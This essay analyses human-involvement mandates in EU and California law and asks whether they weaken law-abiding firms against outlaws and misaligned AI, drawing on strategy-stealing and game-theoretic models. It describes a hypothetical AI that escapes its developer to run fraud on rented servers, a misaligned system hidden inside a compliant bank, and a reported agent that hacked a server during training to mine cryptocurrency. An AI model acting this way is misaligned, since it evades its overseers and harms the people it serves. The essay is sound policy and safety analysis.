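# Human-Involvement Mandates Against Misaligned AI and Outlaw Actors

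## What the rules require and who might ignore them

A human-involvement mandate is a legal rule that a person must approve, supervise, perform or keep ownership of something that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do alone. Legislators in Europe and California have written such rules for biometric identification, dismissals, medicine and legal work, mostly because AI systems make mistakes and someone should catch the mistakes and answer for them. Some people will ignore these mandates, and some AI systems may too. Keeping people involved by law might weaken a society against both, or it might preserve one of its better defences.

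Suppose that a country requires a person to approve every AI decision to move more than 10,000 euros or to change the settings of a live computer network. The country's banks comply. Each waits minutes or hours for approval, but since they all wait, none loses customers to another because of the delay. Meanwhile, a criminal group uses AI to probe the banks' networks and launder what it steals, and nobody in the group approves the AI's decisions. An AI system that copied itself out of the company that trained it is running on rented servers abroad. It earns money by fraud and spends it on more servers, with no one supervising it. The banks are far richer than either opponent, but only they have to wait for approval. How much this delay matters depends first on which decisions require approval.

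### Four forms of mandate

Under approval of each action, the AI system proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. The AI Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024, contains a strict example. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The work of approval grows with the number of actions. An organisation that checks ten matches a day will have little extra work, but a bank whose software makes ten thousand small decisions an hour must slow down or let its approvers sign without looking.

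Under supervision with a veto, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watching can stop it. Article 14 makes this the general rule for high-risk systems. Makers must build these systems so that supervisors can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying on whatever the machine produces. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context, so two compliant firms may watch their systems very differently. Supervision delays work less than approval does because the system keeps running while the supervisor reads, but it protects less when harm occurs before the supervisor understands it.

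A staffing rule goes further, since a person must do the work itself. California adopted two mild ones in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, though AI may still give advice in the exam room. Another new law bars lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). A severe staffing rule, such as one requiring people to write all the software for power stations, would limit the work to human speed, however much computing power was available.

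Under an ownership rule, the AI system may do all the work and make every daily decision, but people keep the proceeds and the right to change course. Company law already treats human managers this way, since shareholders own the profits and can vote out the directors without running the company themselves. A similar mandate might let an AI system run an investment fund as long as named people own the fund, receive its gains and can dismiss the system. This is the least burdensome form of mandate because nobody has to take part in daily operations. Its weakness is that the right to change course depends on the owners understanding what the system is doing, and is useless against a system that will not give way.

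### What the law requires in October 2026

Three laws illustrate the current state of mandates to keep people involved in decisions. Each contains such a rule, but only the oldest rule, in the EU's data protection law, applies so far.

Article 14 belongs to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that this category covers AI in certain regulated products and AI meant for eight listed areas of use, including justice and education. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was originally due to apply in full by 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended it, postponing the high-risk duties but leaving the wording of Article 14 unchanged. According to the law firm Steptoe, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The two-person check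 on biometric matches falls under the earlier date, and Article 14 imposes no obligations before then. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes to late technical standards, late preparations by national authorities and a compliance burden heavier than legislators had expected.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of an online loan application. A company may still decide automatically where a contract makes this necessary, where a law allows it or where the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result. In the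 terms used above, Article 22 requires approval as the rule and offers something like a veto, on request, in the exceptions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) traces the postponement of the high-risk duties to a wider package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025. The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 in that package, so the wording may change.

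California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The law therefore requires human approval of each action, and the approver must look at evidence. It is unclear how often this requirement will apply, because the statute does not define "primarily relies". The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) expects litigation over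 this gap. The law is also narrower than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors too, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

All three cover a small part of what AI systems do. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents, meaning systems that pursue complex goals through many steps with little supervision, mostly count as AI systems under the AI Act but need not count as high-risk. An agent that manages a warehouse's stock of spare parts would probably never fall under Article 14. The rules that do apply to agents fit them badly. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, compared more than 40 regulatory documents from Europe, the United States and Asia and found a "human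 oversight paradox", in which the duty to keep a person in control conflicts with the autonomy people buy such systems for. They studied legal texts and did not measure how much this conflict burdens firms, but the burden should grow as agents work alone for longer. People who fear that mandates will weaken the law-abiding are thinking mainly of broader rules that would require human involvement at every step of research, trading, network defence or arms production.

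Current rules already exempt some of that work. SB 947 excludes firewalls, antivirus software and spam filters from its definition of an automated decision system, and it does not apply where a federal defence or national security contract reasonably requires such a system. Under the AI Act, police and border authorities may skip the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The firewall clause is weak evidence by itself, because a law about dismissals would hardly have slowed firewalls anyway. Together, though, these exemptions show that legislators can write a mandate that leaves automated defence alone.

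### Principals, misaligned AI and outlaws

A mandate binds people and organisations, so it affects an AI system only through whoever is responsible for that system. An AI system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which in the opening case is the bank. An aligned system tries to do what its principal wants, while a misaligned one pursues ends that its principal does not want.

An AI system can be aligned in this sense and still do its task badly, because alignment requires only that it try. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It seems to have been trying to make a profit and managing the shop badly. A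 misaligned system would have diverted the money to some purpose of its own, and might have kept better accounts.

An outlaw is a person, group or state that ignores the mandate, or an AI system that acts outside any law-abiding principal's control. Outlaws and misaligned AI overlap but are not the same. A criminal group's AI may be aligned, since it does what the criminals want. An AI system that has escaped and runs on rented servers is both misaligned and an outlaw. A misaligned system can also operate inside a bank that obeys every rule, with a login, a budget and a principal who suspects nothing.

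Current laws do little to restrain outlaws. SB 947 carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and officials can enforce it only against an employer they can find. ITPro lists those officials as the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors. The AI Act applies abroad, to any provider that puts a system on the EU market and to systems whose output people use in the EU, but criminal groups do not register their tools for sale. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose models goes much further, and includes measures against misuse and for cybersecurity. Such measures can make it harder for an outlaw to get a capable system, but they do not make an outlaw who already has one wait for human approval.

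### Two answers

The main argument that outlaws need not win comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one. Christiano imagines a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%, and suggests that people might then hope for at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things that humans like. The reasoning, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, is that if the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, each group should end up with as much as the AI does.

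One objection is that the mandate weakens those who obey it. Christiano's hope depends on human groups being as effective as the AI, and a mandate makes them less effective. Where the AI can buy, build or attack at once, they must first find an approver, or pay a person to do work that the AI does for the price of electricity. Applying the rule equally to all banks doesn't solve this, because outlaws won't follow it. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith argues more broadly that even in a world that has solved technical alignment, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake. On this view, human involvement is another disadvantage that only the law-abiding would accept. Carlsmith is discussing the long-term future, after human labour has become obsolete, so he doesn't estimate what a rule that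 starts in 2027 would cost anyone.

The opposite answer is that a mandate is among the few checks that reach misaligned AI. A misaligned system inside a bank that obeys the mandate already has the bank's passwords and money, and no rival or police force is looking for it. A person who must approve its transfers, or who can halt it, stands in its way whether or not anyone suspects it. So does a person who still knows how to do its work, or who owns what it earns. Christiano's 99% also looks less secure on this view, because people hold that share only as long as the AI systems working for them are aligned. If those systems are not, misaligned AI can take the share without any break-in. A mandate could then be worth having even if it slowed the growth of the human share. The reply is that approvers who cannot judge what they sign protect nothing, and Article 14 evidently mentions automation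 bias because of that danger.

The two answers also lead to opposite rules for network defence. People who most fear the criminal group and the escaped system will want to exempt it from any approval rule, much as SB 947 leaves out firewalls. But a misaligned system in charge of the bank's defences could let anyone in, so those who most fear the bank's own software will want a person to approve what it does there.

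## How a rule levels the field, and for whom

A bank that keeps people in its decisions will lose business to rivals that don't, even if every bank's managers would rather keep people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to reach almost every institution. As AI systems get better at choosing investments and suppliers, a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind those that hand over control, perhaps until it cannot compete at all. Costs also favour AI. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also owe minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for staff, and almost nothing comparable for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, fewer of them train for it, so skills run short before AI has fully replaced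 anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that profit from replacing people will also use their growing wealth to influence policy, so a human-involvement mandate would have to survive lobbying by the firms it binds.

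Carlsmith agrees that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, but he does not think people must keep working to keep power. For example, parents who hire a security guard use the guard's labour to serve their own values, and an AI could replace the guard and still protect the children. He thinks keeping human labour important in the long run would require massive constraints on competition, and he doubts that this is the right path. If he is right, an ownership rule might preserve most of what matters. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, owners could struggle to defend their rights once the economy no longer needs them, and staffing rules would be more valuable than they seem.

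### Restraint without a rule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The third version, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow development alone without help from regulators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) accordingly begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The pledge concerned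 pausing rather than human approval, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for dropping it, but competition was part of the reason it gave for abandoning a public commitment.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled such a race in a working paper described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and being first to build highly capable AI is worth a great deal. The more firms enter, the larger the share each devotes to speed. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the race to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Convincing them is difficult, because a policy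 that a company can rewrite is a weaker commitment than a law, which is harder to change.

### When obeying pays

To see what the law adds, suppose two banks must each decide whether to keep people in their decisions or delegate everything to AI. Delegating brings a bank 20, in new customers and saved wages, and costs the other bank 30, partly in lost customers and partly because unsupervised lending makes the whole market more fragile. Each bank ends at 0 if both keep people, and at −10 (20 − 30) if both delegate. Both would rather be at 0, but whatever the other does, each does better by delegating, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

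A mandate adds a penalty. An actor who weighs only the money complies when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from full delegation.

If the penalty is 100 and inspectors catch a bank half the time when it breaks the rule, a bank that delegates faces an expected penalty of 50 for a gain of 20, so it keeps its people. Its rival does the same, and both end at 0 instead of −10. The mandate levels the field in the sense that neither bank falls behind the other by complying, and both avoid a race that neither wanted.

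A hidden group has the same 20 to gain, but the police catch such groups only 5% of the time. It expects to lose 5, so it delegates everything for an expected net gain of 15. With these numbers, the rule deters only actors who face more than a 20% chance of being caught. Legislators could try to deter the group by raising the penalty, but it would have to exceed 400, and a fine cannot take more than the offender owns. Prison can deter people who have no money, but not software.

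Even firms that inspectors can find may save money by breaking the rule. If skipping the human check saved an employer $200 for each dismissal, SB 947's $500 fine would by itself deter the employer only if officials caught more than two in five violations. Many employers who stood to gain from cheating would still obey, out of habit, conscience or fear of a scandal.

The gain from breaking a mandate may also depend on how many others obey it. A group that attacks banks has more to gain if the banks must wait for a person before they respond. If that delay raised the group's gain from 20 to 30, the police would have to catch it 30% of the time instead of 20% to deter it. Widespread obedience can therefore make a mandate harder to enforce against the people it is most important to deter.

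### Who stays outside

Advocates of AI safety rules anticipated this problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Anthropic's change, quotes an earlier warning that voluntary commitments "and even regulation" could be too hard to enforce across the board, so that only responsible actors adhere. The others escape the rules for various reasons, and a remedy that addresses one reason may do nothing about another.

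The law on criminals is usually clear, but finding them is difficult. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how British criminal law applies when an AI agent commits a crime by hiring people ("taskers") through online labour platforms. If a known user tells the agent to rob a bank, the user is guilty, even if the agent plans the robbery and hires a driver. But the user may hide behind a shell company or a service that masks his location, or may run a freely available model that requires no account. There may then be no record of what he asked for. Without one, investigators who found the agent could not tell whether it was following his instructions or had deviated from them, and the driver might be the only person they could identify.

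A state that never accepted the mandate is the opposite case. Other governments may know that its army or banks have removed people from their decisions, but no court can fine it. Krook notes that Britain has been extending its criminal law to corporate fraud, bribery and money laundering abroad. Such laws can work against companies with something to lose in Britain. Against a foreign government, the penalty would have to be something like trade sanctions, which also hurt the country that imposes them. The targeted government may accept the sanctions if it thinks full delegation will make it stronger.

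Under current law, an escaped AI system cannot commit a crime, because it lacks legal personhood and the mental state that most crimes require. Krook considers whether legislators should change this and concludes that punishment would not work. If authorities punish one running copy, its user can open another. If they punish the whole model, they also shut down copies that did nothing wrong. An agent can also copy itself and its information elsewhere before anyone acts. The escaped system in the opening example earns money by fraud, and police who traced its accounts could empty them. Such a system could rationally fear this, but police would seize criminal proceeds with or without a mandate, so the mandate gives the system no additional reason for restraint.

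Some lawyers propose to tie every agent to an identified human owner. Krook describes a version in which an owner's agents together form an "algorithmic corporation" that can sign contracts and that courts can fine into bankruptcy. This might make it easier to enforce a mandate against careless owners, but it would do little about an escaped system, which has no owner who would register it.

A misaligned system inside a firm that obeys the mandate is harder to classify, because nobody there has broken the rule. The bank pays its approvers and passes its inspections. The condition above describes the bank's choice, not the system's. In effect, the threat of a fine keeps the bank from removing the approver, and the approver raises the AI's chance of being caught by an amount that depends on how well they check.

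### What the liability gaps amount to

Krook's scenarios suggest that other law would do little about such a system. In one, a user asks an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to found the company and run the meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people hired may not have known what they were part of. An old English case shows how the law normally deals with a chain like this. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders and not his wife, because she was an "innocent agent." If an AI system takes Saunders's place, there may be nobody to convict.

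Krook reports a real case of such behaviour, in which an AI agent at Alibaba hacked a server during its training to mine cryptocurrency, although its task did not call for this. The agent did not have to escape to do so.

Krook counts 20 outcomes, one for each of four parties (user, agent, developer and tasker) in each of five scenarios. The party is clearly liable in one outcome and not liable in nine, and in the other ten liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. The nine make the gap look wider than it is, because five of them are for the AI agent, which the law cannot hold liable in any scenario, and a crime goes unpunished only if all the other parties escape liability too. Krook is also writing about criminal law, where prosecutors must usually prove what someone knew or intended. Regulators who enforce a mandate may have an easier task, since they need only show that the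 rule required an approver and the firm did not have one, whatever the AI system did. A mandate could therefore give someone a duty in cases where nobody is criminally liable, but only if regulators can find the firm.

Krook does not expect much from requirements to keep a person in the loop. Besides the delay, he points out that it is often unclear which decisions are critical enough to need review. Sending an email is usually routine, for example, but not when it contains company secrets. He also notes that firms have strong economic reasons to drop the supervisors. A mandate answers only this last objection, provided that the penalty is large enough and firms expect inspections.

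Platforms where AI systems can hire people create a further difficulty for some mandates. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents advertise jobs for people, has listed tasks such as taking a photograph and attending a meeting. If a rule merely required a person to press a button, an AI system could perhaps satisfy it by hiring someone who knew nothing about the decision. SB 947's evidence requirement guards against this better than a bare approval rule would, though an outlaw could ignore either one.

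### Rivals who might accept a truce

Agreements, like penalties, can change what an actor does. Whether an agreement can work depends on whether the problem is competition that leaves everyone worse off or conflict with an agent that wants the competitive outcome. Carlsmith thinks people often miss this distinction.

Carlsmith's everyday example of mutually harmful competition is an arms race. Two countries build up weapons because each fears the other, though both would prefer smaller arsenals and money to spend on something else. His more exotic example is a race to colonise the universe, in which every party uses up resources for speed although all would rather go slower. The remedy in both cases is to coordinate through commitments that each side can trust. This may be very hard to arrange, but nobody wants the waste to continue, and Carlsmith has some hope that better technology will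 make such commitments easier. The two banks are in the same position, and a mandate serves as an agreement between them, with inspectors to check that both comply.

Coordination fails against Carlsmith's locusts, which want only to grow. He compares them with a paperclip maximiser, a stock example in discussions of AI risk, which cares only about making as many paperclips as it can. That goal is alien to people, but the maximiser needs resources to make paperclips, so it would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. It and its human rivals could agree to stop burning galaxies. A locust would burn the galaxy for a 1% gain in speed, so it would lose by any such agreement. No one could make an arms treaty with it either, because it likes building weapons. Like a program written always to defect, it would not reciprocate restraint.

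Since locusts will not agree, the alternative is to prevent them from arising or from growing large enough to matter. Carlsmith finds this frightening because such control could become totalitarian, or could stagnate as guilds and monopolies do when they keep newcomers out. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of it, at least against locusts. One commenter on the talk was less worried, and put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Neither view settles much about banks, where the attacker may well have the advantage.

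Of the actors outside a mandate, states are the most like the countries in an arms race. A government that removes people from military decisions often does so because it fears that its rivals will, and its leaders have their own reasons to dislike an army that nobody controls. They can negotiate and admit inspectors. They may still refuse because they expect to win the race or think the other side will cheat, but they might accept different terms.

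Criminals profit when others show restraint and they do not. They are not locusts, because they do not want competition for its own sake, but they are not in an arms race with the banks either. The hidden group above comes out 15 ahead by breaking the rule, so it would want at least that much to stop. If a government paid it, there would soon be more groups to pay. The government could offer individual members leniency in exchange for information, but it could hardly make a treaty with people it cannot identify and whose conduct it cannot check.

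Whether an escaped AI system would accept a deal depends on what it wants. One that needs resources for some further purpose might accept a secure, limited share in return for stopping, if anyone could make such a promise and check that both sides kept it, but one that values only growth will not. The two would be hard to tell apart from outside, because an agent with almost any ambitious goal has reason to begin by gathering money and computing power. The same uncertainty applies to a misaligned system inside a bank, and there nobody knows that there is anyone to bargain with.

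### Whether a weak rule is worse than none

A study that reached the news in July 2026 appears to support the idea that having no mandate may be better than having one that restrains only the law-abiding. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reported its publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study's preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), models two firms that build a product in turn. A developer makes a general AI model, then a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical diagnosis. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue.

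The simplest version has only one quality, safety. The developer raises it from 0 to *a*, at a cost of *a*². The specialist then raises it from *a* to *b*, at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². The product earns *b*. Suppose the firms split this equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each firm's profit is 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety of at least 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist spends 0.2401 and earns 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer also earns 0.245 but spends nothing. The product ends at 0.49, which is less safe than it was without the rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and at the lower end safety falls by about a quarter.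 Laufer, in an article for Fast Company Middle East, describes the developer as expecting the downstream company to pick up the slack.

Laufer and colleagues prove that this effect doesn't depend on those numbers. In every game of this form, unless one firm takes all the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level of safety will backfire if it binds only the specialist. They also prove that minimums on both firms, set slightly above what each would have done anyway, raise both firms' profits and make the product safer. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, for example, each makes 0.25 and safety doubles. As with the two banks, each firm wants the rule to commit the other, because without it neither could trust the other to spend that much.

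This does not apply to actors who ignore the rule. Penalties in the model are strict, so a firm must either meet the minimum or drop out, in which case both firms earn nothing. "Weak" means that the minimum is low, not that enforcement is poor. The product becomes less safe because the covered firm obeys while the uncovered firm legally does less. An outlaw has no share in the banks' revenue and no reason to care how much they spend on safety.

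The result does carry over, at least by analogy, to how a mandate divides duties among those who obey it. A software maker who knows that SB 947 makes employers corroborate its output might spend less on getting that output right, and if the employer's check is only just adequate, workers could end up no better protected. This is less of a risk under Article 14 of the AI Act, which also requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them for oversight. The problem is more serious with a misaligned model. If developers relied on human approvers to catch bad behaviour, they might do less to prevent it in training, even though approvers are less able than developers to detect it.

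Whether a mandate that outlaws ignore is worse than none depends on how much more they can take because of it. Suppose the hidden group also targets the two banks in the example. Without a mandate, the banks race each other and lose 10 each, or 20 in total. With one, they avoid that loss, but the group can exploit the time they spend waiting for approval. The mandate leaves the banks worse off only if the group takes over 20 more from them than it would have without the rule. That threshold rises if approvers also save the banks money by stopping a misaligned system inside one of them. An exemption for defences such as firewalls also helps if it reduces what the group takes, because the banks can act there without waiting and still keep their truce in lending.

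## The argument that aligned AI should copy unaligned strategies

The banks have far more money than the group that attacks them, and they can buy the same AI. If the group's AI finds a good way to make money, the banks' AI can presumably find it too and use it on a larger scale. The group may then grow rich, but it shouldn't gain on everyone else. Christiano's hope that people could keep 99% of the future depends on reasoning like this. He credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. A human-involvement mandate breaks one step of her proof.

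### Taylor's theorem

Taylor considers a game in which players compete for shares of a prize. Each player chooses an action from the same set. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world, X, that the players do not know. No share can be negative, and the shares always add up to 1, so she calls this a unit-sum game. It is symmetric if swapping two players' actions would swap their shares and change nothing else. The prize might be control of all the resources in the universe, and X might be which of those resources will turn out to matter.

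Players who work together form a coalition. A coalition's policy gives the probability of each thing its members might do. For example, a lone player's policy might be to build solar panels with 70% probability and mine for metal with 30% probability.

Suppose there are 100 players, 99 in a coalition and one outsider who chooses solar panels with 70% probability and mining with 30%. The coalition splits into 99 groups of one player each, and each group makes its own random draw with the same probabilities. All 100 players now choose in the same way, and the game is symmetric, so they all expect the same share. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100 of the prize and the coalition expects 99/100.

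This holds whatever X is. If the outsider mines because it has correctly guessed that metal will be valuable, the coalition profits from the guess without having made it. If the guess is wrong, the coalition makes the same mistake in the same proportion. The groups do have to draw separately, because if a single draw determined what all 99 did, the outsider would sometimes be the only miner and might have all the metal to itself.

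Under the general theorem, a coalition that knows the other side's policy and has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. A coalition with two thirds of the players can count on two thirds of the prize. One with 60% can count on only half, because it can form just one group as large as the opposing 40%, and its leftover players may get nothing.

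A reader of the post noted that no better guarantee is possible. Imagine five players who each pick red or blue, with the prize shared equally among those who picked the rarer colour. Two outsiders agree to pick one of each. If the other three all pick the same colour, the outsider who picked the other colour takes the whole prize. If the three split, one of them and one outsider hold the rarer colour and share the prize equally. The three are 60% of the players but can never get more than 50% of the prize.

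In other games, a majority can win much more than its proportional share. Taylor describes one in which players name a number and those who named the most popular number share the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number between 1 and 1,000, an outsider has only one chance in a thousand of picking it. But the majority has to keep the secret, and a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Copying the outsiders' strategy avoids this problem because each group needs only as much internal coordination as the outsiders have, so ninety-nine banks could each copy a criminal group without having to trust one another.

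### What the proof takes for granted

The proof requires the size of the prize to be fixed. If players could destroy part of it, copying would still give the coalition 99% of what remained, but that might not be much.

The coalition must also know the outsider's policy, which a hidden group will try to conceal. Taylor sees a further difficulty even when the policy is visible, because in the real world a good way to gather resources depends on where one is. Someone in a desert cannot copy a neighbour who fishes in the lake by his house, and has to work out that the neighbour is "using the nearest source of food". She therefore thinks each action in her game should stand for a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan. She leaves open how to infer this from another agent's behaviour.

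Finally, the coalition must be able to do whatever the outsider does. A mandate interferes with this condition most directly.

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) judges these conditions too demanding for the theorem to lend much support to Christiano's broader claim. It also explains the claim's odd name. In some symmetric board games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy too. "Stealing" here requires only that both players could have used the same strategy, not that one takes anything from the other.

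### Why Christiano treats copying as the default

Christiano extends the idea from a formal game to a world where actors have many kinds of influence. He expects a human group to gain flexible influence by copying unaligned strategies, meaning resources and power whose use people can decide later. People need this flexibility because, unlike an AI that wants paperclips, they do not yet know what they want in the long run. They can copy the AI's way of acquiring steel without yet deciding what to do with the steel.

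He argues that the total is roughly fixed, because what the distant future could contain depends mostly on faraway stars, which nobody can yet affect. Colonising space sooner would bring in only slightly more resources, since present decisions move the date by decades while astronomical changes take billions of years. He also expects groups with different aims to end up near outcomes where no change would benefit them all, although he admits that bargaining can fail. Apart from the risk of extinction, then, present actions mostly affect how much weight each set of preferences will have.

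Much of that weight comes from controlling resources, and strategies for doing so are the easiest to copy. An aligned system can do what an unaligned one does and have the money paid into a different account. Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone can gain influence by working mainly with people who share their values, but others can match this only if their own values are at least as common. In a parliament with obscure rules, a manoeuvre might help one cause and no other. People might then have to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and Christiano is unsure that even this would be enough.

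He says that the strategy-stealing assumption is not really true, but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it can fail. This suits his aim of setting a manageable goal for alignment research. Researchers would only have to build AI that lets people compete as well as an unaligned system would, not AI that knows what is good for humanity. A legislator has less reason to rely on the approximation, since a law could turn a small failure of the assumption into a large one.

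At least two readers who admired the essay thought Christiano's own list of failures showed that the assumption was mostly false. One of them said that laws, customs and taboos restrain people, and that developers make aligned systems safe partly by making them less powerful, for example by keeping people in the loop.

### What a mandate does to the proof

A mandate restricts what law-abiding groups can do, but not what outlaws can do. Suppose players in Taylor's game can either act at once or wait for a person's approval, and the law makes 99 of them wait. The outsider acts at once, and the 99 groups can no longer copy its policy. The players therefore no longer all choose in the same way, and the inference from symmetry to equal shares fails.

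Taylor's proof has the coalition draw its actions from the outsider's policy, so every action the outsider uses must also be available to the coalition. She remarks that she could have given each player a different set of actions without its mattering, which is true of her definition of a game but not of her proof.

Because the proof fails, the majority has no guarantee, but how much it loses depends on the kind of contest. If players divide the prize in proportion to how effective they are, and acting at once is twice as effective as waiting, the outsider gets 2 parts out of 101 and the majority still gets 98%. If acting at once is ten times as effective, the majority gets 91%. But if the whole prize goes to whoever acts first, the outsider takes everything.

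The proof also depends on what the outlaw does, and it holds if his policy contains nothing that the mandate forbids. An outlaw who plans to buy farmland and hold it for 20 years gains little from skipping a one-day wait for approval, and a law-abiding investor can copy him. But an outlaw who knows the law has a strong incentive to look for strategies that work best when others must wait.

Law-abiding people have always had fewer options than criminals. A bank may not rob its customers or threaten a rival's staff, and no one proposes legalising robbery to help banks compete. One reason is that a majority can stop a minority, as Christiano himself says. Another is that robbery produces nothing, so a country that copied its robbers would be no richer. A human-involvement mandate is different because it forbids actions that are often useful, such as answering an attack immediately or letting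 AI run a factory overnight. Giving these up leaves a society worse off even if no outlaw takes advantage.

### Labour, values and the things valued

How much a mandate interferes with copying depends on which part of an activity it reserves for people. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. In his security guard example, these are the guard's work, the parents' wishes and the children.

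He then describes a common picture of the future in which everyone has a highly capable AI assistant. The assistant earns money and fights wars for its owner, who spends the resources it brings back on whatever he likes. Someone who wants people to be happy and an AI that wants paperclips could behave identically until the last step, when they use their resources for those different ends. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and open to objection in many ways, but thinks something at its core is right. The copying argument depends on that core, because it assumes that labour is interchangeable whatever the values behind it.

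The copying argument applies well to an ownership rule, because such a rule leaves all the labour to AI. A fund under the rule could make exactly the same trades as a criminal group's AI, and only the owners of the profits would differ. The copying would stop if the fund's owners intervened, but the law would not require them to.

A staffing rule reserves the work itself for people. If people must write the software for power stations, for example, the stations cannot copy an attacker whose AI writes its software. The rule limits only the kind of work it covers, so a rule that lawyers must do core legal work would hardly affect a contest over power stations. But if the attacker's strategy depends on an occupation the rule covers, the majority cannot use its greater wealth to copy that part of the strategy.

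Approval of each action lies between these. The AI does the labour, but a person must judge each action, so the restriction depends on how many actions the strategy requires. An AI that proposes one factory a year loses little by waiting for a signature, but an AI cannot make thousands of small trades an hour if someone really checks each one. Supervision with a veto restricts copying less because no action has to wait.

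Carlsmith also distinguishes between two disadvantages that people may face when they use AI to pursue good ends. Developers may find it harder to make a system pursue those ends than to make it pursue something simple, such as clicks. Even if they succeed, the ends may rule out useful methods such as lying. A mandate creates a separate disadvantage, which a firm faces even if its AI is perfectly aligned and the firm has no scruples.

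### Failures on Christiano's own list

Christiano lists eleven ways in which copying could fail, and considers failed alignment the most important. Several would be serious even without any mandate. If every capable AI system wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips. People with other goals could not copy it, and Taylor's 99 groups would be working for the other side.

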